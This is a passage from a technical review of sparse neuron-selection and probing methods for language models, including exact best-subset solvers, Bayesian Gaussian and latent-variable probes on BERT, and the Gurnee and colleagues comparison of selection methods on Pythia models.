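Some newer methods are faster but don't prove that their answer is optimal. Hazimeh and Mazumder (2018), in *Fast Best Subset Selection*, combine coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, with a local search that exchanges selected variables for unselected ones. In the running example, forward selection stops at B with D or E, and a single exchange then reaches the best pair. A local search can still miss the best set if it reaches one that no small exchange improves. Dedieu and colleagues extended the approach to classification in their software package L0Learn. It penalises each selected variable instead of fixing k, so finding a set of exactly k variables may take extra work for some values of k.

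Dedieu and colleagues also developed an exact method called integrality generation. At first, it requires only a few switches to be 0 or 1 and lets the others take values in between. It then extends the requirement to more switches as needed. On some problems, this reduced the solving time from hours to seconds.

Another approach reduces the number of candidates. *The Backbone Method for Ultra-High Dimensional Sparse Machine Learning* (2020) solves many smaller problems on subsets of the variables and collects the variables chosen in the solutions. It then runs an exact solver on that collection. Unlike the mean-difference filter before OSP, it can keep D and E if they appear in the same subset. But the solver's proof of optimality covers only the collected variables.

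The papers report the following problem sizes:

| Method | Loss | Reported size and time | Proof of optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting planes, Bertsimas and colleagues | logistic or hinge | tens of thousands of examples and variables, in minutes | yes |
| Integrality generation, Dedieu and colleagues | logistic, hinge or squared hinge | about 50,000 variables with few examples, in minutes | yes |
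| L0Learn, Dedieu and colleagues | logistic, hinge or squared hinge | about 1 million variables, in times similar to the lasso's | no |
| Backbone method | squared | about 10 million variables in minutes, 100 million in hours | only for the variables kept |

A layer of Pythia 6.9B, with 16,384 neurons, is within all of these ranges, but an exact solver might still not finish on it, because the time also depends on the number of examples, the penalty and the correlations between neurons. Dedieu and colleagues note that the related cutting-plane method for regression handles large problems when the variables are weakly correlated or the ridge penalty is strong. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) introduced that method and reports proofs of optimality within seconds for problems with hundreds of thousands of examples and variables.

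To save time on large datasets, *Stochastic Cutting Planes for Data-Driven Optimization* (2021) calculates each cut from a random sample whose size grows with the square root of the number of examples. On sparse regression with a million examples, this was more than 30 times faster than using all the data and reached the same solution. Probing datasets can also be very large, since every token can be an example.

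Most recent work focuses on speeding up the slowest step, raising the lower bound. Liu, Rosen and colleagues (2023), in *OKRidge*, developed faster bounds for squared loss and proved optimality orders of magnitude sooner than Gurobi did with existing formulations. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, addressed generalized linear models, which include logistic regression. They use the perspective relaxation, in which each switch sⱼ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the ridge penalty on a weight becomes wⱼ²/sⱼ, so lowering sⱼ below 1 increases the penalty. The minimum of the relaxed problem is a lower bound for a whole branch of the search, and they find it with repeated gradient steps instead of a slow general-purpose solver.

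Gradient steps also suit graphics processors, which can do many simple calculations at once. In *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs*, Liu, Lodi and Shafiee (2026) report computing bounds orders of magnitude faster and making branch-and-bound scale much better to large problems. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) processes many branches together instead of one after another. *El0ps* (2025) is a Python toolbox of exact methods for problems that penalise the number of non-zero weights.

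## Bayesian probes that can score any subset of neurons

Greedy searches and exact solvers train a new probe for every set of neurons they evaluate. Two methods from research on grammar in BERT instead train one probe on the whole layer and use it to score any subset. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues developed the first for intrinsic probing, their term for finding which neurons encode a property and how many are needed to encode it. Extrinsic probing, the more common kind, only tests whether a classifier can detect the property.

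### One Gaussian for each class

Deleting weights from an ordinary linear probe doesn't produce the best probe for the remaining neurons. In the running example, B's weight should rise from 1.26 to 1.5 when C is removed, but the fitted probe doesn't show this.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore model the activations themselves. For each value y of the label, such as "past" or "present", they fit a Gaussian to the activation vectors x of the words with that value. It has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and its density is

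N(x | μ, Σ) = |2πΣ|^(−1/2) · exp( −½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ).

Any subset of the variables in a Gaussian is also Gaussian, and μ and Σ already contain its parameters. To get the model for B and D, we delete the entries for A, C and E from each mean vector, and their rows and columns from each covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then gives the classifier for a subset S:

p(y | x_S) = p(y) N(x_S | μ_{y,S}, Σ_{y,S}) / Σ_{y′} p(y′) N(x_S | μ_{y′,S}, Σ_{y′,S}),

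where p(y) is the share of words with the value y. For B alone, this automatically gives the correct weight of 1.5.

The method selects neurons greedily, at each step adding the one that most increases the log-likelihood of the labels on held-out words. The order in which it adds them is the Gaussian ranking. Selecting 50 of BERT's 768 neurons requires scoring 37,175 sets, but all the scores come from one fitted model, and the largest matrix to invert has 50 rows.

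In the running example, the Gaussian ranking matches forward selection and adds B first, then D or E. But scoring a subset takes so little compute that other searches are possible, such as scoring every pair of neurons. A layer of BERT has 294,528 pairs, and each would need only a two-by-two matrix per class. In the example, this search would find D and E. The 2020 study used only the greedy search.

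This probe is linear only if the classes have the same covariance matrix. Otherwise, the boundary between them is a curve, such as an ellipse or a hyperbola, and the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis. It can use neurons that differ between the classes only in their variance, such as the earlier one that is at 3 without the concept and at 0 or 6 with it. A neuron that ranks high in the Gaussian ranking therefore may not suit a k-sparse linear probe.

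### The prior on means and covariances

A covariance matrix for 768 neurons has 295,296 distinct entries, but rare grammatical values provide few words for estimating them. The Irish training data, for example, contained only 177 plural words. With fewer words than neurons, some weighted sums of the neurons have the same value for every word, so their estimated variance is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

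Torroba Hennigen and colleagues deal with this by placing a prior, a probability distribution chosen before fitting, on each mean and covariance matrix. They use the Gaussian-inverse-Wishart prior. Its inverse-Wishart part is a distribution over covariance matrices, and its Gaussian part is a distribution over the mean with covariance Σ/k₀. After n observations, the posterior has the same form as the prior, so an exact formula gives its most probable values:

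μ* = (k₀μ₀ + n x̄) / (k₀ + n),

Σ* = [ Λ₀ + nΣ̂ + (k₀n / (k₀ + n)) (x̄ − μ₀)(x̄ − μ₀)ᵀ ] / (ν₀ + n + d + 2).

Here x̄ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance of the data, and d is the number of neurons. The prior mean μ₀ is the data's mean, and Λ₀ is the data's covariance matrix with the off-diagonal entries set to zero. Adding Λ₀ gives every direction some variance, so Σ* always has an inverse. Setting k₀ = 0.01 gives the prior mean one hundredth the weight of a single word, and ν₀ is d + 2.

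With these settings, the prior also makes the Gaussians for rare values much too narrow, which leads to overconfident predictions. For the Irish plurals, the denominator n + 2d + 4 is 1,717, but the numerator contains only about 178 times each neuron's variance, so the fitted variances are about 10% of those in the data. For English singulars, with 55,978 training words, they are about 97%. Refitting the model on only the 50 selected neurons would lessen the problem, because the Irish variances would then be about 63% of those in the data.

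A fully Bayesian classifier would average its predictions over all plausible means and covariances instead of using the most probable ones. Each Gaussian would become a Student's t-distribution, whose heavier tails allow for uncertainty about the parameters. It could still score any subset of neurons, because any subset of the variables in a multivariate t-distribution also follows a t-distribution. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found the point estimate sufficient for their purposes and left the fully Bayesian version to future work.

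### BERT and fastText in 36 languages

The main experiment compared multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word a vector of 300 numbers regardless of context. The data were sentences in 36 languages, annotated with grammatical attributes such as number, case, gender and tense. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues fitted the Gaussians on the training data, selected 50 neurons on the validation data and measured the results on the test data.

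They reported normalised mutual information, which is mutual information divided by the label's entropy and equals 1 if the activations determine the label. With two neurons, fastText averaged 0.306, about twice BERT's figure, but with 50 its lead was only 0.053. FastText needed roughly 10 neurons to encode an attribute and BERT about 35, after which further neurons added little. These numbers are closer as shares of each model's vector, at 3.3% for fastText and 4.6% for BERT.

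Results differed from the average for some languages and attributes. BERT's two best neurons carried more information than fastText's in the Indic languages, and its best 50 carried more about animacy, gender and number. FastText did better on most other attributes.

The figure of 35 neurons is not a reliable estimate of how many BERT uses. It is the point where a curve from a greedy search flattens, which can happen because the remaining neurons carry little new information or because the Gaussian model can't use what they carry. The study found little or no gain in accuracy from using the full vector instead of 50 neurons, but it used the same Gaussian probe for both, so this result doesn't rule out the second explanation.

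Antverg and Belinkov later raised separate concerns about how much this probe memorises and how weakly its chosen neurons affect BERT's predictions.

### Neurons that are not Gaussian

Adding a neuron can never reduce the true mutual information between the activations and the label. But when Torroba Hennigen and colleagues plotted the Gaussian probe's estimates for grammatical case in five randomly chosen languages, the estimates fell after a certain number of neurons. They attribute this to neurons that a Gaussian describes badly. In their main results, they therefore report the highest estimate from any smaller subset of each set. This estimate is still a valid lower bound on the true mutual information, but reporting it hides the declines.

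A poor Gaussian fit can also affect which neurons the method selects. Using a mixture of Gaussian and Cauchy distributions instead, the study found two fastText neurons that were informative about grammatical number in Portuguese but whose joint distribution did not look Gaussian. The Gaussian probe had not favoured this pair.

An informative neuron can get a bad score. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a neuron's activation is 4 on half of the positive examples and 1% of the negative ones, and 0 on the rest. Knowing the activation then gives 0.28 bits of information about the label.

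The Gaussian for the negative class has a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so an activation of 4 is almost ten standard deviations away. When a negative example has this activation, the probe assigns almost all the probability to the positive class, and the log-likelihood falls by 68 bits. Such examples make up 0.5% of the data, but they reduce the estimate of mutual information to −0.23 bits. A greedy search would therefore select a neuron that carries no information over this one. Yet the Gaussian probe classifies 74.5% of examples correctly, which is the best possible result for this neuron. A logistic probe would reach the same accuracy and the full 0.28 bits.

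This example resembles a neuron inside an MLP, which may be close to zero on most tokens and strongly active on a few. *Expected Attention* (2025) cites earlier findings that the vectors entering attention and MLP layers tend to look Gaussian, while those inside the layers look more like a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured MLP activations in a small model with 3,072 neurons per layer. After training, the values just after GELU in the first block had a skewness of 10.9 and an excess kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of 138. Both are zero for a Gaussian. However, these figures describe the distribution across neurons on the same token, while the probe's assumption is about a single neuron's values across tokens.

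BERT's output coordinates probably fit the Gaussian assumption better. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined layer outputs in Llama 3.2 3B separately for each concept in five datasets. Average skewness was close to zero, and average kurtosis was between 3.2 and 4.0, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. At least 91% of neurons in every dataset passed their normality test, which allows moderate deviations. But they tested neurons one at a time, which doesn't show that the neurons are jointly Gaussian, as the probe also assumes.

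The Gaussian ranking is therefore a risky choice for MLP neurons. Selecting by accuracy would reduce the damage from rare large activations. Another option is to transform the activations first, for example by replacing them with their ranks, but this can't guarantee that they will be jointly Gaussian.

### Training one probe on random subsets

The second method makes no assumption about how activations are distributed. Stańczak and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the label directly from a random subset of neurons, with all other activations set to zero. They redraw the subset throughout training, so the same weights have to work reasonably well for many subsets. To score a particular subset afterwards, they again set all other activations to zero.

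Setting a neuron to zero removes it without side effects only if its average activation is near zero. Otherwise, zeroing the neuron also shifts the probe's total, and one constant b can't correct the shift for every subset. Centring the activations first avoids this. MLP neurons that are usually close to zero need little correction.

Formally, the method treats the subset S as a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that the model averages over:

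p(y | x) = Σ_S p(y | x, S) p(S).

The prior p(S) gives every subset the same probability. BERT's 768 neurons have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, so nobody can compute this sum directly. The solution is to introduce a second distribution over subsets, q(S), which is easy to sample from. Multiplying and dividing by q(S) turns the sum into an average:

log Σ_S p(y, S | x) = log Σ_S q(S) · [ p(y, S | x) / q(S) ].

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. For 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the first is −0.69 and the second −1.20. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

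log p(y | x) ≥ Σ_S q(S) log[ p(y, S | x) / q(S) ] = E_q[ log p(y, S | x) ] + H(q).

E_q is the average over subsets drawn from q, and H(q) is the entropy of q. Training raises this variational lower bound by adjusting the classifier's weights and the parameters of q. Since the prior is uniform, log p(S) is the same for every subset and does not affect training. The first term therefore rewards correct predictions on the sampled subsets, and the second rewards variety among them.

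The entropy can be as large as 768 × log 2 ≈ 532, whereas guessing a balanced yes-or-no label gives a loss of only 0.69, so the entropy term, which rewards variety, can easily outweigh the prediction loss. Stańczak and colleagues found that multiplying the entropy by 0.01 improved results slightly. The scaled objective is still a lower bound, because the entropy of q is never negative, but a looser one.

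In the running example, suppose each neuron has a 50% chance of being in the subset, the activations are centred, and the loss is the squared error (y − u)². The best shared weights are then those of an ordinary probe trained on data in which the correlations between neurons are half as strong. This table gives each probe's squared error when it can use only one neuron. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.

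| Available neuron | Probe trained on that neuron alone | Probe trained on all five | Probe trained on random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| D or E | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The probe trained on all five neurons makes C look the least useful, because C adds little when B is present. Training a probe on random subsets gives C a larger weight, because some subsets contain C without B, and all the neurons then appear in the correct order. The errors for B and C are still higher than in the first column, because the probe uses the same weights for every subset. A greedy search with this probe again chooses B and then D or E.

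### Drawing the subsets and adjusting the probabilities

Stańczak and colleagues test two forms of q. In Poisson sampling, each neuron j joins the subset independently with probability

πⱼ = e^(φⱼ) / (1 + e^(φⱼ)),

where training adjusts φⱼ. If every φⱼ is zero, the subsets contain 384 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A probe trained on such subsets gets practically no experience with sets of ten, which are the most interesting ones for sparse probing.

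Conditional Poisson sampling first draws the size of the subset, with every size from 1 to 768 equally likely. It then draws a subset of that size with probability proportional to the product of its members' weights, wⱼ = e^(φⱼ). About one draw in 77 contains ten neurons or fewer. To get probabilities that add up to 1, we have to divide by the sum of these products over all subsets of size k. Building the sum up one neuron at a time keeps this manageable:

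Z(k, j) = Z(k, j − 1) + wⱼ Z(k − 1, j − 1),

where Z(k, j) is the sum over subsets of size k from the first j neurons. The two terms cover the subsets without and with neuron j. This form of sampling takes more computation, because the time to compute the entropy and its gradient grows with the square of the number of neurons, compared with linear growth for Poisson sampling.

Updating the classifier's weights is straightforward. The method draws M subsets, computes the usual gradient for each and averages them. Updating φ is harder because φ determines which subsets the method draws. The REINFORCE estimator, which comes from reinforcement learning, uses the identity

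∇ E_q[f(S)] = E_q[ f(S) ∇ log q(S) ] ≈ (1/M) Σₘ f(Sₘ) ∇ log q(Sₘ),

where f(S) is the log-probability that the probe gives the correct label. (The published formulas omit the division by M.)

For Poisson sampling, the gradient of log q(S) with respect to φⱼ is 1 − πⱼ if neuron j is in the subset and −πⱼ if it is not. Suppose πⱼ is 0.5, and f averages −0.1 with the neuron and −0.7 without it. The estimates then average ½ × 0.5 × (−0.1) + ½ × (−0.5) × (−0.7) = 0.15, so φⱼ rises and the neuron appears more often. Each estimate is correct on average but noisy, because it uses only a few subsets to estimate the gradient for all 768 neurons. Stańczak and colleagues drew five subsets at a time, which worked adequately in small trials.

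### What "Bayesian" means in the two methods

The Gaussian method places a prior on the means and covariances but assigns no probabilities to subsets of neurons. It keeps only the most probable parameter values, so the final classifier does not account for uncertainty about them, and the prior's practical role is to stabilise the covariance matrices.

The latent-variable probe has a prior over subsets of neurons and uses a distribution q to approximate the posterior. It learns a point estimate for each classifier weight, with an elastic-net penalty during training.

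Neither method gives the probability that a particular neuron belongs to the best set. The latent-variable probe learns a φⱼ for each neuron, but Stańczak and colleagues use these values only to draw subsets during training. They choose the final neurons with a greedy search on validation data, as in the Gaussian method. The uniform prior doesn't affect that choice either, because it assigns the same probability to all subsets of a given size.

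### Scores on random subsets

Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on 29 language-attribute pairs, such as Finnish tense, across Arabic, English, Finnish, Polish, Portuguese and Russian. For each pair, they drew 100 random subsets of multilingual BERT's neurons at each of five sizes. The linear baseline is the elastic-net probe of Dalvi and colleagues, trained on all 768 neurons, with neurons outside each subset zeroed at test time. This baseline is equivalent to a latent-variable probe that always draws the full set.

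The table gives the average normalised mutual information on test data:

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Poisson | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Linear | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian | −0.15 | −1.20 | −3.97 | −61.70 | −413.80 | −1,067.08 |

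A negative score means that the probe's probabilities are worse than using each value's overall frequency. The linear probe, trained only on the full set of neurons, did best on that set but had negative scores on subsets of up to 100 neurons. Poisson sampling did worse than conditional Poisson sampling on small subsets but matched it by 250 neurons, as expected from the sizes of their training subsets.

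The Gaussian probe's average scores make it look worse than it typically is. With 50 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe beat it in only 58% of the experiments, so a minority of very bad scores must account for much of the difference in the averages. With 250 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe did better in 99% of the experiments.

The Gaussian probe was, however, the most accurate at every size up to 250 neurons. With 50 neurons, it classified 80% of words correctly, compared with 73% for conditional Poisson and 59% for the linear probe. With all 768 neurons, its accuracy was 87% even though its mutual information was −1,067, which would mean an average loss of 1,068 bits per word for a label with one bit of entropy. The probe was usually right, but it was extremely confident when it was wrong, as with the constructed neuron above. Stańczak and colleagues suggest that its curved boundaries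 explain why it does well on small sets.

For six of the 29 combinations, they also retrained a separate probe on every subset. They call this the upper bound because each probe's weights only have to work for its own subset.

| Probe | 10 neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained for each subset | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Conditional Poisson | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
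| Poisson | −0.10 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Sharing weights loses the most information when the set is small. Conditional Poisson reached 40% of the retrained probe's mutual information with 10 neurons, 58% with 50 and 97% with 500. Its scores therefore underestimate how much a small set encodes, even if they rank small sets well. Refitting a probe on the chosen neurons would recover the lost information.

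Unlike the Gaussian method, the latent-variable approach also works with classifiers that have hidden layers. Adding one hidden layer raised normalised mutual information on 50 random neurons from 0.21 to 0.26, and a second added almost nothing.

### Selected neurons

Stańczak and colleagues also let each probe select its own neurons greedily. For small sets, the Gaussian probe performed slightly better than the conditional Poisson probe. For larger sets, both latent-variable probes achieved much higher mutual information than the Gaussian probe. The Gaussian probe probably does better here than on random subsets because greedy selection can avoid the neurons that the probe models badly until no better ones remain.

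Since each probe scored its own selection, without a common refitting step, this comparison doesn't establish which method chooses better neurons.

Later studies have used the Poisson version, which takes less computation, to compare languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) selected the top 50 neurons for 14 grammatical categories across 43 languages. For a given category, two languages shared about 20% of their selected neurons on average, compared with about 6.5% for random sets of 50 from 768. In multilingual BERT, the overlap was statistically significant in 40% of language pairs for grammatical number, but in none for mood. The study selected neurons by performance on the test data, so it had no separate data to confirm the selections.

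*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) applied the same probe to layer outputs in BLOOM, a multilingual text generator, at several points during training. It used three versions with 560 million to 1.7 billion parameters and again selected 50 neurons. A model fine-tuned on an English task generally did better on the same task in languages that shared more of the selected neurons with English. In each of the two smaller models, the overlap almost disappeared at one point in training, and this cross-lingual transfer fell to nearly random levels. English performance also fell at those points, so the loss of overlap may reflect a general deterioration of the model.

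## Five selection methods and a random baseline compared on Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues ran five of these methods on the same neurons and labels: mean difference, the F-statistic, L1 probe weights, mutual information and OSP. They also included a baseline that picks neurons at random. The results are in an appendix to their 2023 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

### Models, features and scoring

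The seven Pythia models range from 70 million parameters, with 6 layers and 12,288 MLP neurons in total, to 6.9 billion parameters, with 32 layers and 524,288 neurons. The list of datasets adds up to 157 yes-or-no features:

- 67 grammatical features of single tokens, such as part of speech;
- 27 properties of whole passages, namely their language, programming language or source;
- 21 compound words;
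- 17 facts about people, such as their occupation;
- 14 features of LaTeX documents;
- 11 features of plain text, such as capital letters.

For every model, layer and feature, each method selected one to eight neurons from the 1,024 with the largest mean difference or, for OSP, from the top 50. Gurnee and colleagues then refitted a logistic regression on the selected neurons, giving both classes equal weight, and measured F1 on held-out data. They kept the best layer's score for each model and feature, then averaged these scores over models and features. If every feature was tested on every model, each F1 in the table is an average of about 1,100 scores.

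| k | Random | Mean difference | F-statistic | L1 weights | Mutual information | OSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.856 | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.863 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.876 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.897 | 0.880 | 0.896 |
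| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.902 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.902 |
| Runtime (s) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 53.0 |

L1 ranks last of the five methods at k = 1, fourth at k = 2, second from k = 3 to 5, and first from k = 6 onward. This fits how its weights work, since they measure what a neuron contributes alongside the others rather than its value alone. In larger sets, that helps L1 avoid redundant neurons, which the three filters cannot detect. The penalty strength may also have affected the ranking, because Gurnee and colleagues tuned their settings on a small subset of models and features and then used them everywhere.

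The gaps between methods look small in F1. Gurnee and colleagues describe the top methods as always within 1% of each other, which is true of the best two at any k. The gap between the best and worst of the five is 0.014 at k = 1 and 0.020 at k = 8. The gap looks larger when measured in neurons, and it is considerable for a study of how few neurons encode a concept. L1 reaches an F1 of 0.890 with five neurons, while mean difference needs eight.

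Mean difference and the F-statistic have almost identical scores, although only F corrects for each neuron's spread. On standardised activations, the two would rank neurons in the same order if the sign of the difference were ignored. The published formula uses unstandardised activations, so the scores may be close because the neurons with the largest differences had similar spreads, or because the two methods chose different neurons that worked equally well.

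### How strong the random baseline is

A probe that always answers "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share p of positive examples in the dataset, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This averages about 0.33 over the 157 features, compared with 0.573 for a probe on one random neuron.

Two parts of the procedure help the random baseline. The initial filter applied to all the experiments, so the random neurons presumably also came from the 1,024 with the largest mean difference. The score comes from the best of up to 32 layers, so random selection gets up to 32 chances to find a good neuron. Gurnee and colleagues still conclude that even random neurons contain substantial information about the features.

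Eight random neurons score 0.755, less than a single neuron chosen by any of the five methods. But the best method's advantage over random selection falls from 0.259 at k = 1 to 0.151 at k = 8. The advantage also shrank as more neurons were selected in *NeuroActiSep*, and in a Qwen model the selected neurons did not beat the random average at any set size.

### Why a provably optimal method can lose

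OSP is ahead of L1 up to k = 5 and slightly behind it at larger k. At k = 1, its F1 is 0.001 lower than that of mean difference. These results don't contradict OSP's proof of optimality, which concerns the penalised hinge loss on the training data, whereas the table reports F1 on new data after refitting with a different loss.

Many of its searches also reached the 60-second limit without a proof, which is unsurprising at larger k because fifty neurons form about 537 million sets of eight. The average runtime of 53 seconds is consistent with this. If each value of k counts as a separate run, an immediate finish at k = 1 and seven timeouts would give about this average, though other combinations would too.

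The timeout cannot explain the near-tie with mean difference at k = 1. According to *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, when only one neuron is needed, fitting a probe to each neuron separately is equivalent to running an exact solver, and faster. With 50 candidates, that takes 50 small probes. The near-tie suggests there was little left to gain among those 50 neurons, at least by minimising this loss.

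OSP's L2 penalty, which often had to be fairly strong, may also have brought its choices closer to those of mean difference. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that every example lies inside the margin, where the hinge loss is 1 − yu. If both classes have equal weight, each neuron then lowers the penalised loss in proportion to its squared mean difference, regardless of the other neurons in the set, so the best k neurons are those with the largest absolute mean differences. OSP outperformed mean difference from k = 2 upward, which suggests that the penalty was usually weaker than this.

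Finally, L1 could choose from about 20 times as many neurons as OSP, which was limited to the top 50. The best set of eight may include neurons outside those 50. Running L1 on the same 50 neurons would separate the effect of this limit from the effects of the timeout and the penalty, but the published comparison doesn't include this test.

### The initial filter and mean difference

Mean difference is the only one of the five methods that the initial filter cannot affect, because its top eight neurons are always among the 1,024 that the filter keeps. The other methods might have chosen neurons that the filter removed, such as a neuron with a small gap and a very small spread, or a pair like D and E in the running example.

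The direction of the effect is uncertain because the filter removes some useful neurons but also many weak ones that an L1 probe might fit by chance. A layer of Pythia 70M has only 2,048 neurons, so it would have been feasible to run every method except OSP on that model without the filter. Without such a test, the small gaps between methods show only that the choice of method matters little among neurons that pass the mean-difference filter.

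### Averages and individual features

An average can hide large differences between features. If a method gains 0.05 on a fifth of the features and loses 0.01 on the rest, its average rises by only 0.002, even though the choice of method matters a lot for that fifth. The table gives neither error bars nor the number of features on which each method performs best.

The average also depends on the mix of features. Grammatical features of single tokens make up 43% of the list, while languages, programming languages and text sources together make up 17%. The methods could rank differently for a researcher who studies whole passages. The list also leaves out two kinds of feature that Gurnee and colleagues tested but did not find in small sets of neurons: whether a factual statement is false, and whether a token has a particular prefix or suffix. For false statements, the best layer reached 90%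 accuracy only with about 1,024 neurons.

Choosing the best layer by its held-out score makes all the results somewhat optimistic, because the same data are used to select the layer and measure performance. It also means two methods' scores for a feature may come from different layers, so the table doesn't always compare choices from the same set of neurons.

Methods with similar scores may still choose different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* compared the neurons chosen by an L1 probe with those that individually separated human from machine-written text well, as measured by AUC. The overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.05 to 0.19, even though both methods used the same data.

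The overlap is low partly because the sets differ in size. For text from four of the language models, L1 chose between 4 and 13 times fewer neurons than the AUC ranking. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the overlap could not exceed 0.25 when the smaller set is 4 times smaller, or about 0.08 when it is 13 times smaller. The result for GPT-2 text is better evidence that the methods disagree, because they chose nearly the same number of neurons. An overlap of 0.19 or less between sets of equal size means that they share at most about a third of their members.

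### Runtimes and the recommended methods

Choosing neurons at random takes almost no time, so the random baseline's 0.26 seconds are probably mostly refitting and scoring, which every method also does. Subtracting this leaves selection times of about 0.04 seconds for mean difference, 7.5 for L1, 32 for mutual information and 53 for OSP. Mutual information is a poor trade-off here because it takes about four times as long as L1 and scores lower from k = 2 onwards.

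Gurnee and colleagues recommend a method for each of three situations:

- mean difference, if the experiments must be extremely fast or cover a great deal of data;
- adaptive thresholding, if speed matters less and the study covers a wide range of k;
- OSP, if the study needs a formal guarantee and can afford the computation.

The advice does not mention L1, although L1 has the highest score from k = 6 onward and takes about a seventh of OSP's time. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding, so the scores do not support the advice on it.

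Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast method to find promising neurons and layers, then an exact method to improve and check the selection. The OSP experiments test a version of this, since their candidates came from a mean-difference ranking. Compared with mean difference alone, the exact stage adds 0.004 to F1 at k = 2, 0.009 at k = 3 and 0.012 at k = 8. An L1 probe on the 1,024 filtered neurons adds 0.004 at k = 3 and 0.016 at k = 8. On these figures, the exact stage is worth the extra computation mainly for sets of two to four neurons, or when a proof of optimality matters.

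### Repetitions since 2023

No study since 2023 appears to have repeated the full comparison on newer models. Repeating it exactly would require the original version of the Pythia models, which EleutherAI had updated by the time the paper came out.

Later studies have mostly adopted one method without comparing it with others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, probed Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 113 tasks. They selected sparse-autoencoder features by absolute mean difference and then trained an L1 probe on them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used the same tasks and ranking to study MLP neurons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, also scored neurons one at a time in their main experiments, ranking sparse-autoencoder neurons by F1. They count a concept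 as present only if all the selected neurons are active, so their results don't apply directly to linear probes.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* comes closest to repeating the comparison. It compares mean difference with L1 and presents them as the two best-performing methods from the 2023 study. In the published table, however, OSP scores higher than mean difference at every k above 1, so it belongs in that group. On Pythia 70M, the later paper finds that L1 leads at small k and mean difference overtakes it at larger k, which reverses the pattern in the table.

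Several differences between the two experiments might explain the reversal. The 2025 study used artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. It probed the output of a middle layer, mainly through sparse autoencoders, instead of MLP neurons. It scored probes by the correlation between their output and the label, averaged over concepts, instead of by F1. It also made some concepts, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together in the training data but not in the test data, so a probe scored lower if its neurons responded to the wrong concept. L1 overtook mean difference at larger k in 2023, but it may not do so on a different model or kind of data.

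## Three rankings tested with swapped probes and with interventions

The Pythia comparison refitted the same kind of probe after every selection method and measured only how well that probe predicted the label. Antverg and Belinkov also varied the probe and tested whether changing the selected neurons changed the language model's predictions.

They compared the elastic-net ranking, the Gaussian ranking and Probeless on multilingual BERT and on XLM-R, a multilingual model from Facebook. Both models have 768 coordinates per layer. The labels covered 13 grammatical attributes in Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. Few attributes exist in every language, so there were 52 pairs of language and attribute. Testing each pair at layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 combinations per model.

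Antverg and Belinkov simplified the elastic-net ranking of Dalvi and colleagues, who had merged separate neuron lists for each label value. The simplified version sorts neurons by their average absolute weight over all label values. It worked better in early tests, but a label value with large weights can now dominate the ranking.

### Swapping the probes

Earlier studies had tested each ranking with the probe that produced it, so a high score could come from the neurons or from the classifier. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by testing every ranking with both a linear probe and a Gaussian probe, which let them change either the neurons or the classifier while holding the other fixed. They used each of the three rankings in its normal order and in reverse, plus a random order, and trained both probes on the first k neurons for k up to 150.

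They sorted the results into three patterns:

| Pattern | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking | Bulgarian definiteness, layer 7 |
| Gaussian probe ahead | Beyond some k, the Gaussian probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own ranking | Hindi part of speech, layer 12 |
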